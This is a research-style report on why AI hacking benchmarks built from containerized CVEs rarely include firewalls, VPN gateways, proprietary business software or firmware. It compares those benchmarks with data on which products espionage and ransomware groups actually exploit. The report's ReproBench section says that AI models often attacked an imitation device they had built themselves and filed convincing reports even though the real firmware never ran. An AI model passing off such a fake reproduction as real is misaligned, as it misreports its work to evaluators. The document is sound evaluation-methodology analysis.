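# Closed-source appliances and firmware that containerized CVE benchmarks cannot reproduce

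## Appliances, firmware and what a vulnerability benchmark needs

A vulnerability benchmark is a set of hacking tasks on which researchers score AI models. For many recent benchmarks, researchers take security flaws that are already public, rebuild the affected programs in software containers on their own machines, and ask a model to break into them. This works well for open-source programs, which anyone may download and run. It works much less well for firewalls, VPN gateways and commercial business software, because vendors sell these as closed products, often with hardware attached. Spies and ransomware gangs often break into organisations through such products. A high score on one of these benchmarks is therefore good evidence of skill against, say, a WordPress plugin, but much weaker evidence of skill against a firewall, and how much weaker depends partly on why the benchmark leaves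 firewalls out.

### The basic terms

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is the public catalogue of software flaws. The CVE Program's *Terminology* page defines a CVE ID as a unique identifier for one vulnerability and marks "CVE" alone as ambiguous. In everyday use, "a CVE" means the flaw itself, according to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* glossary entry.

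A known vulnerability, also called an n-day or one-day, is one that somebody has publicly disclosed, usually with a fix available. A zero-day is a flaw that somebody finds or exploits before a fix is public. Benchmarks use these terms a little loosely. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a set of 40 web-application flaws, runs each task in a "one-day" setting, where the model gets the catalogue's description of the flaw, and a "zero-day" setting, where it gets none. The second setting is a reasonable way to simulate an attacker who doesn't know about the flaw, but the flaw is public in both.

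Programmers write source code, which people can read. For many languages, a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine code that a processor executes. Open-source projects publish their source under a licence that lets others use and redistribute it. Proprietary vendors mostly ship only binaries. Missing source code and a restrictive licence are separate obstacles, though they usually occur together. For example, a commercial web application written in a scripting language may reach the customer as readable source under a licence that forbids copying it.

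Containers and virtual machines differ in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system that manages memory, processes and hardware. A container packages a program with its files and libraries but uses the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own complete operating system, including a kernel. Docker's *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications* gives typical sizes of tens of megabytes for a container image and tens of gigabytes for a virtual machine, and adds that virtual machines can be slow to boot. Docker sells container software, but nobody disputes the direction of the comparison.

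For a benchmark, size is a smaller problem than the kernel, which a container shares with its host. A Windows program will not normally run in a container on a Linux host, and neither will a firewall that depends on its vendor's modified kernel. An ordinary container is also unsuitable for flaws in the open-source Linux kernel, because the model would be attacking the kernel of the researcher's own machine. A virtual machine avoids all of these problems because it runs its own kernel, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start.

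An appliance is software and an operating system that a vendor sells as a closed unit, often with its own hardware. Many appliances are also edge devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from CISA and the FBI in the US and the NCSC in the UK, names load balancers, firewalls, routers and VPN gateways as examples. It warns that state-backed attackers exploit edge devices whose manufacturers no longer issue updates.

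Firmware is the software that comes with a device and runs on its hardware. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists several definitions, and the most common describes programs in read-only memory that cannot change while they run, which fits the chip in a keyboard better than a modern router. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on the firmware of routers, cameras and similar devices, describes a firmware image as a proprietary binary package that contains dozens of programs. The vendor has compiled them for MIPS or ARM processors, whereas most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors. Opening the image yields a whole file system, often with a small web server inside, which is frequently where the flaw lies.

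### Five requirements

He and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks nearly always give the model a target that already works, in the form of source code, a container or a running service. Someone had to prepare that target, but the published score doesn't show how hard this was or which targets the benchmark's creators gave up on. The preparation must meet five requirements for other people to be able to repeat the task.

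1. The researchers must obtain the exact vulnerable version. A release that already includes the fix is useless as a target, and the current release is the one that vendors want customers to download.
2. They need permission to use the software in this way and to pass it on, so that other laboratories can run the same task.
3. The software has to run, and run far enough for the flaw to be reachable. A web application without its database may start and still show nothing but an error page.
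4. Every attempt has to begin from the same state, so somebody or something must reset the target in between.
5. An oracle, meaning an automatic check, has to decide whether the attempt succeeded.

A vulnerability benchmark needs to reset its target between attempts. Zhu and colleagues ran three AI agents on 40 tasks in two settings, five times each, for a total of 1,200 attempts. If one attempt leaves behind a new administrator account, the next agent may use it to get in and be credited with a success.

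An oracle can miss a successful attack or give credit for one that never happened. The one in CVE-Bench recognises eight outcomes, and Zhu and colleagues concede that it will miss a successful attack of any other kind. False credit is the greater risk in ReproBench, by He and colleagues, where the model starts with only a CVE number and has to find and run the firmware itself. In 204 of 450 runs (45.3%), the model built an imitation of the vulnerable device and attacked that instead. The crashes were often real and the reports convincing, but the vendor's program had never run. An oracle that looked only for a crash would have passed many of these runs. ReproBench caught them by withholding all credit for the last two phases of the work unless the real firmware had been running. Its scorer is itself a language model reading logs, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but an oracle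 still needs to check that the real firmware ran.

### An open-source example

One of the CVE-Bench tasks concerns Tutor LMS, a WordPress plugin for online courses. In versions up to 2.7.0, the plugin failed to check a visitor's permissions before some operations, so a stranger could add, change or delete data. WordPress and the plugin are free and open-source, so the benchmark's developers can download the old version and republish it in the benchmark, which meets the first two requirements. Two containers run the target, one for the website and one for its database. To reset it, the tester deletes both and starts fresh ones from the same images.

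The oracle sits in the same container as the website. On request it tests whether

- the site still answers;
- a secret file has reached a collection address;
- a new file has appeared on the server;
- the table of posts has changed;
- the contents of a secret database table have reached the collection address;
- the administrator account has had a new login;
- an ordinary user has gained administrator rights;
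- the server has contacted a forbidden address.

A third container holds a reference exploit, which proves that the task has a solution.

Even here, Zhu and colleagues report that setting up the application and reproducing the exploit took 5 to 24 person-hours per vulnerability. Once somebody has done this work, others can reuse it with little effort. With Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable container environments, the user copies the collection, opens the folder for a given CVE and starts the environment with one command. Vulhub is meant for researchers and teachers, so a benchmark author would still have to add an oracle.

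### Four classes of target

Software falls into four classes according to how many of the five requirements it meets. Class A is open-source software that runs in a container. Class B is proprietary software that customers license and install on an ordinary operating system, such as a commercial mail server or file-transfer product. Class C covers appliances that the vendor also supplies as virtual machines. Class D is firmware that exists only for its own hardware. The table shows the usual case for each class, and some products differ from it.

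| Class | Exact old version | Permission to share | Running it | Reset | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open source, in a container | Public archive | Yes | Easy | Seconds | Can sit beside the program |
| B: proprietary, ordinary operating system | Often customers only | Usually no | Container or virtual machine | Seconds to minutes | Can sit beside the program |
| C: appliance as virtual machine | Often customers only | Usually no | Virtual machine | Minutes | Mostly has to watch from outside |
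| D: firmware for its own hardware | Varies by vendor | Usually no | Needs the device or an emulator | Slow on a real device | Mostly has to watch from outside |

In class A nothing fails, apart from exceptions such as the kernel flaws above. In class B the problems are mostly legal and commercial. The program installs on a normal Windows or Linux system that the tester controls, so the tester can easily run it, reset it and check its files. But the tester may not have the right to share copies, and may struggle to get last year's version.

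Class C is larger than one might expect. *VM-based routers integration*, from the manual for Containerlab, a free tool for building test networks, notes that many routing products come only as virtual machines. It lists those the tool can start if users supply the disk images, including Fortinet's FortiGate, Palo Alto's firewall software, Cisco's ASAv and FTDv, Check Point's CloudGuard, F5's BIG-IP and Juniper's vSRX. These are mainstream corporate firewalls and gateways, so the fact that they are appliances is a poor explanation for their absence from a benchmark.

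Requirements one and two fail in class C much as they do in class B, and the oracle is also harder to set up. Containerlab wraps the virtual machine in a container, but a command sent to that container runs in the wrapper, not in the appliance. A tester has to log in through the appliance's own management interface, as a customer would. There is no direct equivalent of the CVE-Bench checker, which sits next to the program and reads its files. Resetting is slower but manageable. Deutsche Telekom's *vrnetlab*, the project Containerlab took its wrapper from, lists a start-up time of a few minutes for one Cisco router. At three minutes each, the 1,200 attempts in the CVE-Bench experiment would need 60 hours of booting, which could be split across several machines.

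Class D fails the running requirement, and therefore the reset and oracle requirements too. Without the device, the tester has to rehost the firmware, or run it in an emulator, and firmware that expects particular chips and stored settings often fails to start. He and colleagues scored AI models on each phase, and the models averaged 13.9 points out of 15 for gathering information about the flaw but only 3.7 out of 20 for getting the vulnerable service to run. These scores are for AI models working alone, and experienced people would do better. However, the benchmark included only flaws whose firmware could be obtained, so it leaves out the worst cases.

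The classes apply to editions of a product, so one brand can belong to more than one class. MikroTik, for example, sells physical routers and also offers its router operating system as a virtual machine. Six of the 16 ReproBench runs that triggered a flaw in real vendor code did so by booting that virtual edition. If both editions contain the flaw, the target belongs in class C, even if it looks like class D.

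### Three claims about a missing product

When someone says that a benchmark could not include a certain firewall, they may mean that the firewall cannot be put in a container, cannot be shared publicly, or cannot be reproduced at all. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

The vrnetlab project shows the difference between the first two. Its users start commercial routers from Cisco, Juniper, Nokia and Arista in containers with an ordinary Docker command. But the project distributes no router images, because the vendors' licence agreements forbid it, so users have to obtain the vendor's file and build their own image. The container is also just a wrapper around a virtual machine. As Deutsche Telekom puts it, "A container is no thinner than a VM if the container contains a VM!" It has to run with privileges that defeat Docker's security features, which is a risk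 in a test that asks a model to break into systems. Kernel flaws present the opposite problem, because anyone may share the vulnerable code but running it requires a virtual machine.

The third claim, that a flaw cannot be reproduced at all, is much stronger, and people rarely establish it. It holds only if the vulnerable version survives nowhere outside the vendor, or if the software runs only on the vendor's own servers. A laboratory that buys the physical firewall with the old firmware still on it can reproduce a class D flaw without an emulator. Two of the ReproBench flaws involved download addresses that were dead or blocked by region, and almost no run obtained the firmware. Even when an old version is unavailable online, a second-hand device might still carry it.

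The claims also have different consequences. If a product merely does not fit in a container, more engineering work can solve the problem. If nobody may share the product, a laboratory with a licence can still test its models and publish the score, but outsiders cannot check that score on the same target. Only in the third case is it impossible to measure a model's skill against the product, however much anyone spends.

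## What espionage and ransomware groups exploit

A benchmark without firewalls is misleading only to the extent that attackers exploit firewalls. Checking this requires comparing the benchmark's mix of targets with a reference distribution, the mix that a given kind of attacker exploits. More than one reference distribution is needed because spies, ransomware gangs and spyware companies attack different products, and each product's share also depends on whether one counts flaws or break-ins.

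### Zero-days in 2025

Google's threat intelligence team publishes a yearly count of the zero-days that attackers have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023.

Of the 90 zero-days, 43 were in enterprise products, meaning the software and appliances that organisations run, and 47 were in products for end users. Security and networking products accounted for 21 of the 43. The team also identified 14 zero-days in edge devices, some of which are among the 21. Operating systems for phones and computers accounted for 39, more than any other category, and browsers for less than a tenth of the total.

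On these figures, a benchmark without edge devices would miss about 16% of the zero-days, a noticeable gap that would hardly make the benchmark useless. However, the total combines attackers with very different goals.

Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state-sponsored espionage groups involved edge devices and security appliances. China-linked groups were the most active, with at least ten zero-days. The numbers are small, so two or three wrong attributions would change the share noticeably, but even 40% would be far above 16%.

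Commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware and the exploits that install it, overtook state espionage groups in 2025 for the first time in Google's records. They mostly attack phones and browsers, so a benchmark meant to represent them needs phones much more than firewalls. A container is not enough to reproduce their browser attacks, even though the core of a browser like Chrome is open source. Charrier and colleagues found that every one of the year's browser sandbox escapes, the exploits that get out of the browser's protective enclosure, relied on the operating system or hardware underneath. One attacked a software library for Qualcomm's graphics chips.

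Google attributed nine zero-days to groups that were probably or certainly after money, up from five in 2024. Attackers reportedly used two of the nine in operations that led to ransomware. Two cases are too few to show what ransomware gangs exploit, and these gangs also use flaws that are already public.

### Known vulnerabilities

In 2025, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, found the first evidence of attacks on 884 flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that for about 29% of them, the evidence dated from the day the CVE was published or earlier. For the rest, the evidence came later or the CVE was still unpublished. Zero-days are therefore a minority of exploited flaws, and benchmarks are right to include n-days.

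Edge devices were the largest category in VulnCheck's count, with 191 flaws, or 22%. Content management systems followed with 163, most of them in the WordPress ecosystem, and then other open-source software with 129. The last two categories make up a third of the total. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), which covers January to June, content management systems alone made up a third of the 495 flaws. If the reference distribution is all exploited flaws, container benchmarks cover a good part of it, and a WordPress plugin is a typical target.

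But a count of everything anyone exploits includes many automated attacks on cheap equipment. VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026) looks more closely at 181 of the edge-device flaws. The largest group, 72 flaws, was in wireless routers, while only 22 were in firewalls. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, had targeted 35 of the 181. Ransomware campaigns had used seven others, all in corporate products from Fortinet, SonicWall, Ivanti and Citrix.

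The label "edge device" therefore covers two quite different sets of targets, home routers, which mostly belong in class D, and corporate gateways, several of which belong in class C. A benchmark built from router and camera firmware, such as ReproBench, probably represents a botnet operator's targets better than a ransomware gang's.

The US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is narrower. CISA, the agency that maintains it, added 245 flaws in 2025. In October 2023, CISA introduced a column marking flaws known to be used in ransomware campaigns, to help organisations decide what to fix first (CISA, 2023).

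SecurityWeek, citing an analysis by the security company Cyble, reports that ransomware groups had exploited 24 of the flaws added to CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2025. The vendors it names are Citrix, Oracle, Fortinet, Ivanti, Microsoft, Mitel, SAP and SonicWall, all of which sell mainly proprietary products. CISA also changes the ransomware field for older flaws without announcing it. GreyNoise's *Unmasking CISA's Hidden KEV Ransomware Updates* compared daily copies of the catalogue and found 59 such changes during 2025. Edge and network products made up 34% of them and Microsoft products 27%.

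Vendor counts for the whole catalogue are less useful. A repost by HEAL Security lists 100 ransomware-related flaws for Microsoft, 13 for Fortinet, 12 for Ivanti and 11 for Oracle. These totals go back many years, and CISA added many old flaws soon after launching the catalogue. Aviatrix's *Anatomy of the KEV Catalog* counts 555 additions in 2022 alone. Microsoft's lead is large enough to hold despite some distortion, but the exact ratios aren't a good guide to current attacks. None of these counts separates open-source from closed-source products.

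### Espionage and ransomware compared

The most useful split for judging benchmarks is by both attacker and product type. *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) linked 52 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers to state-sponsored and other named groups, and 39 to ransomware and extortion groups. Some flaws appear in both columns below, and a dash means the category does not appear for that kind of attacker.

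| Product type | State-sponsored and other named groups | Ransomware and extortion groups |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise software | 18 | 15 |
| Network edge | 17 | 7 |
| Drivers | 2 | 8 |
| Browser and mobile | 3 | – |
| Open source | 3 | – |
| Operating system | 2 | – |
| Virtualisation | – | 3 |
| File transfer | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 52 | 39 |

Edge products account for 33% of the flaws in the first column and 18% in the second. Only the first column lists open-source software as a separate category, at 6%, whereas it makes up about a third of VulnCheck's count of all exploitation. A benchmark that reflects what attackers in general exploit could therefore still be a poor match for these groups.

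The largest category in both columns is enterprise software, including products from Microsoft, SAP, Oracle and Commvault. Most of it is class B, meaning proprietary software that runs on an ordinary operating system. For ransomware, the missing product is about twice as likely to be a business application as a firewall, although discussions of missing targets tend to concentrate on firewalls. This is somewhat encouraging, since class B software is easier to run and score than an appliance.

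Five of the eight driver flaws come from a single vendor, Paragon Software. Attackers use these flaws to gain higher privileges on a Windows machine they have already entered, which takes a different skill from breaking in. Without the driver flaws, the edge share for ransomware would be 23% instead of 18%.

The table understates the importance of open source because a count of flaws gives a widely exploited one the same weight as an obscure one. The most widely exploited flaw of 2025 was React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182), in React Server Components, an open-source framework for building websites. It became public in early December, and by the end of the month Condon and colleagues had linked it to attackers from China, North Korea and Iran, a ransomware family and three botnets. Cisco Talos' *Year in Review Vulnerabilities Old and New and Something React2* also includes widely deployed open-source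 components among attackers' priorities, along with network appliances. Espionage groups are willing to attack open-source software when enough of their targets run it.

Researchers' interests differ from attackers'. Of the ten flaws with the most public exploits, eight were in open-source projects. Condon and colleagues explain that open code is easy to get and doesn't require "hunting for vulnerable commercial downloads". A third of the 2025 ransomware flaws had no known public exploit, so somebody would have to write one before a benchmark author could use it to prove that a task has a solution.

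### Counting break-ins

The figures above count each flaw once, whether attackers used it a single time or against hundreds of companies. Data from incident investigations corrects for this but usually includes less detail about the products.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on investigations by Google's incident-response business. Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, accounting for 32% of the 2025 cases in which investigators could identify how attackers got in. In Verizon's annual breach study, exploitation began 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the study covered November 2024 to October 2025, and that exploitation overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Eclypsium, which sells device security, puts the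 dataset at more than 22,000 confirmed breaches.

Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) gives a different ranking, attributing 24.6% of its incidents to exploitation and 43.9% to attackers logging in to valid accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication. The companies have different customers and categorize incidents differently, so the disagreement is unsurprising. Exploitation probably starts roughly a quarter to a third of serious break-ins.

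Of Mandiant's ransomware cases, 30% began with access that another group had already gained, 27% with an exploit and 20% with password guessing. Mandiant describes one ransomware group, UNC6276, that entered through VPNs with stolen or guessed passwords. ("UNC" is Google's prefix for activity its analysts have not yet matched to an established group.) Attackers can therefore enter through a VPN gateway without exploiting a flaw in it, and an exploitation benchmark would not measure that attack even if it included the product.

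The flaws Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. All three are class B business platforms, not edge devices. This is consistent with the large enterprise-software category in the table and makes class B harder to treat as a side issue.

Mandiant links one group that deploys Akira, the ransomware it saw most often in its investigations, to known flaws in edge devices. It describes UNC5807, an espionage group that overlaps with the group publicly known as Salt Typhoon, as systematically exploiting VPN products and routers. Mandiant doesn't publish a breakdown of all its exploit cases by product type, so the share of break-ins through edge devices can't be determined from this source.

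### Four flaws, by class

Four flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 show how the reproducibility classes apply. The first three are in server or network products, and the last is in a desktop program.

| Flaw | Product | Attackers | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-0282 | Ivanti Connect Secure, a VPN gateway | UNC5221 (espionage), also ransomware | C |
| CVE-2025-21590 | Juniper's Junos OS, which runs its routers and firewalls | UNC3886 (espionage) | C if a virtual edition has the flaw, otherwise D |
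| CVE-2025-61882 | Oracle E-Business Suite | CL0P extortion campaign | B |
| CVE-2025-8088 | WinRAR, a file-archiving program | UNC2165 (criminal) and others | B |

Ivanti supplies Connect Secure as a virtual appliance as well as on its own hardware, so a laboratory doesn't need the hardware. Charrier and colleagues attribute the zero-day attacks to UNC5221, a China-linked espionage group, and VulnCheck lists the exploited flaw among the seven edge-device flaws linked to ransomware. A task based on this flaw would therefore count towards two reference distributions.

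The Juniper flaw is harder to classify. It is in the Junos OS kernel, which rules out an ordinary container, but Juniper has virtual products that run Junos, including the vSRX firewall on Containerlab's list. A tester would have to confirm that the virtual edition contains the same flaw and that the attack works there as it does on a physical router. If not, the task needs the hardware. An attacker also needs privileged access to the device before using the flaw. The benchmark would have to give the model that access at the start, so it would test what an attacker can do after getting in.

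Oracle E-Business Suite is a set of programs for finance and other company business, which customers install with a database on their own servers, without special hardware. Oracle has offered the installation files for evaluation, but a benchmark author would need to check the terms and whether the available release is vulnerable. The suite is far larger than a WordPress plugin, so preparing a task would probably take longer than it did for CVE-Bench.

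Attackers were exploiting a flaw in Oracle customers' systems by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed, and sent extortion emails to executives in late September. They claimed a connection to CL0P, an established extortion brand. They stole data and threatened to publish it. Whether this counts as ransomware depends on the definition, and Condon and colleagues group extortion with ransomware.

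WinRAR is the easiest of the four to obtain, since anyone can download a trial version. But it's proprietary, and a free download doesn't imply a right to republish old copies. The flaw affects the Windows program, so the task needs a Windows virtual machine. Simulating the victim is harder. An attacker has to get somebody to open a malicious archive, so the task needs a script that opens it as the victim would and an oracle that checks where the archive's files end up.

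Charrier and colleagues report that UNC2165, which overlaps with the Russian criminal group Evil Corp, used the WinRAR flaw as a zero-day in July 2025. Other attackers used it in the same period, including one with suspected links to RomCom, a group that has carried out both espionage and crime.

None of the four flaws is in class A, and only the Juniper flaw might be in class D. They are illustrations, not a random sample, so they can't show what share of attacks falls in each class.

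### How reliable the numbers are

The data probably understates attacks on edge devices. Companies install detection software on laptops and servers, but most routers, firewalls and VPN gateways cannot run it. Charrier and colleagues say their count of 14 edge-device zero-days is likely too low for this reason.

Lost evidence makes the problem worse. Espionage groups have installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on such appliances. Mandiant found that intruders in these cases had been inside for 393 days on average, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. The record of how the attackers got in has often gone by the time anyone investigates, so the case is left out of the statistics on entry routes.

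Attribution is also uncertain. Condon and colleagues report that 22 of the 39 ransomware flaws (56.4%) came to light through zero-day exploitation by financially motivated attackers, while Google counts nine zero-days for all financially motivated groups. The two teams use different sources and rules for linking a flaw to a group, and Condon and colleagues warn that such links often surface months after the investigation. Even so, the gap is too wide to put much trust in a precise percentage from either team.

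For espionage, the edge share is about 33% on the VulnCheck count of flaws and just over 50% on Google's count of zero-days. For ransomware, it is 18% on the VulnCheck count and 34% among the KEV entries that changed status in 2025. These figures measure different things, so they are not the ends of a confidence interval, but a calculation of benchmark bias should still use ranges about this wide and treat espionage and ransomware groups separately.

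The KEV catalogue is also biased by how CISA selects flaws for it. It included only 43 of the 181 edge-device flaws that VulnCheck studied. VulnCheck suggests that CISA leaves out many products sold mainly outside the United States, devices too old to receive a fix, and consumer equipment that federal agencies rarely use. The catalogue therefore omits many home routers but keeps the corporate products that espionage and ransomware groups prefer. That may help in studying those groups, but it makes the catalogue a poor guide to exploitation as a whole.

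The ransomware column in the CISA catalogue marks each flaw "Known" or "Unknown", and "Unknown" does not mean that ransomware groups haven't used it. GreyNoise found entries that later changed from "Unknown" to "Known", one of them 1,353 days after the flaw entered the catalogue. Any count of ransomware-linked flaws for 2025 will therefore probably rise.

Counting by CVE can also distort the shares. The 2025 attacks on SharePoint involved four CVEs, so one campaign against one product can add four to the enterprise total. Charrier and colleagues give a similar warning about phones, where several of the year's exploits combined three or more flaws. The count can also miss flaws. They describe an exploit for a SonicWall remote-access appliance that used three flaws in sequence, one of which the vendor had fixed in March 2024 without assigning a CVE. A benchmark that draws its tasks from the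 CVE list could not have included that flaw, and a reference distribution built from the same list would not show that it was missing.

Espionage and ransomware groups sometimes exploit the same flaws. Tenable's *Edge infrastructure under siege* identifies 12 CVEs that both state-sponsored and criminal attackers exploited. Tenable, which sells vulnerability management products, concludes that defenders must prepare for every kind of attacker at once. A benchmark task built on one of those 12 flaws would better match what both groups exploit.

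## How benchmark selection rules leave out proprietary products

None of the four flaws classified above could have become a CVE-Bench task, even if their dates had fitted. WinRAR is a proprietary desktop program and its flaw affects only Windows, so it fails to meet three of the benchmark's rules. Oracle E-Business Suite comes much closer to qualifying, since employees use it through a browser and companies can run it on Linux. It is ruled out mainly because it isn't free and open source.

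### From all CVEs to 40 tasks

Zhu and colleagues started from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's database of CVEs, and kept a flaw only if it met six conditions:

1. Its publication date fell between 1 May and 14 June 2024.
2. Its severity score was at least 9.0 out of 10, which counts as critical.
3. It was in a web application.
4. The application was free and open source.
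5. The flaw did not depend on a particular platform, such as Windows.
6. The researchers managed to reproduce it.

The NVD covers both proprietary and open-source products, so the candidates included commercial software until the open-source rule removed all of it. How much it removed is unclear, because the rules are listed without a count for each step. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the NVD tracked more than 40,000 flaws in 2025. At that rate, a rough estimate for 45 days is 5,000 flaws, and the 40 tasks would be less than 1% of them.

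The rules give no indication that Zhu and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce a proprietary product, so the lack of firewalls in CVE-Bench is not evidence that firewalls are hard to set up.

Two of the other conditions would remove many of the same targets even without the open-source rule. Microsoft SharePoint, one of the three products in which Mandiant most often encountered exploited flaws, runs only on Windows. A minimum severity score of 9.0 removes most flaws that require existing access to the machine, because that requirement lowers the score. These include the kind of Windows driver flaws that ransomware groups use after breaking in.

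Zhu and colleagues used a fixed date range to avoid sampling bias, which is better than picking famous or easy flaws by hand. But a date range can't correct the bias introduced by including only open-source software. The paper lists its restriction to 40 web flaws from one short period as a limitation, but it doesn't list the open-source rule, which probably matters at least as much to anyone worried about espionage or ransomware.

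Of the 40 tasks, 12 are in content management systems such as WordPress, 7 in AI or machine-learning software, 6 in business management software and 4 in monitoring tools. The remaining 11 include three software libraries, two online shops and a mail server. Content management systems account for 30% of the tasks, close to the one-third share that VulnCheck found among newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The benchmark includes Dolibarr and SuiteCRM, open-source programs that do some of the same work as the SAP and Oracle suites on a much smaller scale.

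At 5 to 24 person-hours each, the 40 tasks would have taken one person 200 to 960 hours, or 5 to 24 working weeks.

### Where other benchmarks get their flaws

Larger benchmarks mostly start from a collection of vulnerabilities for which much of the reproduction is already done. The main one is OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source projects by fuzzing, which means feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. It has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects since 2016. For each vulnerability, OSS-Fuzz stores the input that caused the crash and keeps checking whether the project has fixed the flaw. A benchmark author can therefore get the vulnerable version, the fixed version and an input that triggers the flaw with little extra effort.

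*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned this archive into 1,507 tasks from 188 projects. The model gets the source code and a short description of a flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. Each program is compiled with a sanitizer, a set of built-in checks that make it crash with a report when it misuses memory. The input must crash the old version but not the fixed one. This shows that the model can reach the flaw, but not that it can use the flaw to break into a system. *CyberGym* leaves out flaws with vague descriptions, crashes that no longer occurred and near-duplicates. It needed no filter for proprietary software because OSS-Fuzz doesn't contain any.

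Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SEC-bench* from OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. They started with 38,201 entries and looked for memory flaws in C and C++ programs. Only 4,836 entries had good enough documentation, and 898 of those came with a sanitizer report. AI agents reproduced and fixed 200 of the 898, and those 200, or 0.5% of the starting entries, became the benchmark.

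In the last step, the agents built the software in 81.7% of cases, triggered the flaw in 39.4% of the successful builds, and found a working fix for 69.2% of the flaws they had triggered. Two projects, the multimedia toolkit GPAC and the image-processing program ImageMagick, account for 74 of the 200 resulting tasks.

SEC-bench drew its candidates only from open-source software and still dropped 99.5% of them. CVEs are normally left out of benchmarks, so a missing firewall is not unusual in itself. But proprietary products were never in the candidate pool, so they could not be among the few flaws that were included.

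*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the source code and an input that already triggers the flaw. The model must turn this input into an attack that runs its own code on the target and retrieves a secret. Of the 898 tasks, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (the JavaScript engine inside Chrome), and 193 are in the Linux kernel. Wang, Schiller and colleagues found 403 candidates for V8 but could validate fewer than half.

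ExploitGym has no appliances because its sources are all collections of open-source bugs. The container format is not the real obstacle, since ExploitGym starts a separate virtual machine for each connection to a kernel task and could, in principle, run a virtual firewall appliance in the same way.

ExploitGym has some relevance to proprietary products, since Chrome contains V8 and many appliances run on the Linux kernel. However, its V8 tasks use a stand-alone test program, so the model attacks V8 without the rest of Chrome.

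*ExploitBench* (2026), by Lee and Brumley, covers 41 known V8 flaws and gives credit for partial progress. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later paper on AI exploitation, describes ExploitBench's scale as 16 milestones in five tiers. The lowest tier is reaching the faulty code, and the highest is taking control of the program.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, wanted new tasks for testing a defence against AI attackers, so they built a set of 20 called alt-cve-bench, in the same format as CVE-Bench. They had no open-source rule. A flaw qualified if

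- the attacker could reach it over ordinary web traffic alone;
- the CVE-Bench oracle could detect the result;
- a public channel such as Docker Hub, GitHub, PyPI or npm offered the exact vulnerable version;
- each request in the exploit finished within five seconds.

All 20 programs that Roh and colleagues chose are open source, including Jenkins, Drupal and Grafana. The version rule caused trouble even for these. The researchers planned to use version 2.1.0 of the database CouchDB but found no published image of any vulnerable 2.x version, so they used version 1.6.1 instead.

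| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the flaws | Target | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 | NVD, 1 May to 14 June 2024 | Web applications | Public, but not part of the task |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | OSS-Fuzz | C and C++ programs | Supplied to the model |
| SEC-bench | 200 | OSV | C and C++ programs | Supplied to the model |
| ExploitGym | 898 | OSS-Fuzz, OSV, and bug collections for Chromium and Linux | Ordinary programs, V8, Linux kernel | Supplied to the model |
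| ExploitBench | 41 | Known V8 flaws | V8 | Public, and the model gets the patch |
| alt-cve-bench | 20 | CVEs from 2017 to 2023 | Web applications | Public, but not part of the task |

Every target in the table belongs to class A. A few other benchmarks use compiled programs or firmware, as ReproBench does, but these are separate projects with their own scores.

### Written rules and inherited limits

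Zhu and colleagues exclude proprietary software with a written rule, and Lee and colleagues state that SEC-bench targets open-source projects. CyberGym and ExploitGym exclude proprietary software as a result of their choice of data.

Some benchmarks would be easier than others to extend to proprietary products. If Zhu and colleagues dropped their open-source rule, their next search of the NVD would return commercial web applications, and they could start obtaining them. Changing CyberGym's stated scope would not be enough. CyberGym would also need another source of flaws and triggers, and probably another oracle, because it adds its sanitizer checks by recompiling the source code. ExploitGym would be easier to extend, since its main check is whether the model has retrieved a secret from the target, and a tester can place a secret in a program without having its source.

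The alt-cve-bench rule falls between the two. A closed-source product would satisfy it if the vendor left old versions on Docker Hub. But vendors often release old versions of proprietary products only to customers, so in practice the rule heavily favours open source.

Wang and colleagues say that ExploitGym leaves out targets such as Windows, iOS and Android, but they don't mention firewalls or VPN gateways. These are also missing because of the data ExploitGym uses, which readers can overlook unless they know what OSS-Fuzz and the other sources contain.

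### Reasons for choosing open source

The authors have good reasons for these choices. Zhu and colleagues give significance, transparency and reproducibility as the aims of their selection rules. For CyberGym, Wang and colleagues chose memory flaws because these account for more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and because sanitizers detect them reliably. (Microsoft's products are largely proprietary, so the type of flaw is relevant well beyond open source, even if the programs in CyberGym are not.)

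Expert time is also a serious constraint. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux software, about 10 hours each, with the source code freely available. A benchmark author with a fixed budget can therefore choose between a fairly large set of open-source flaws and a smaller set that includes commercial products.

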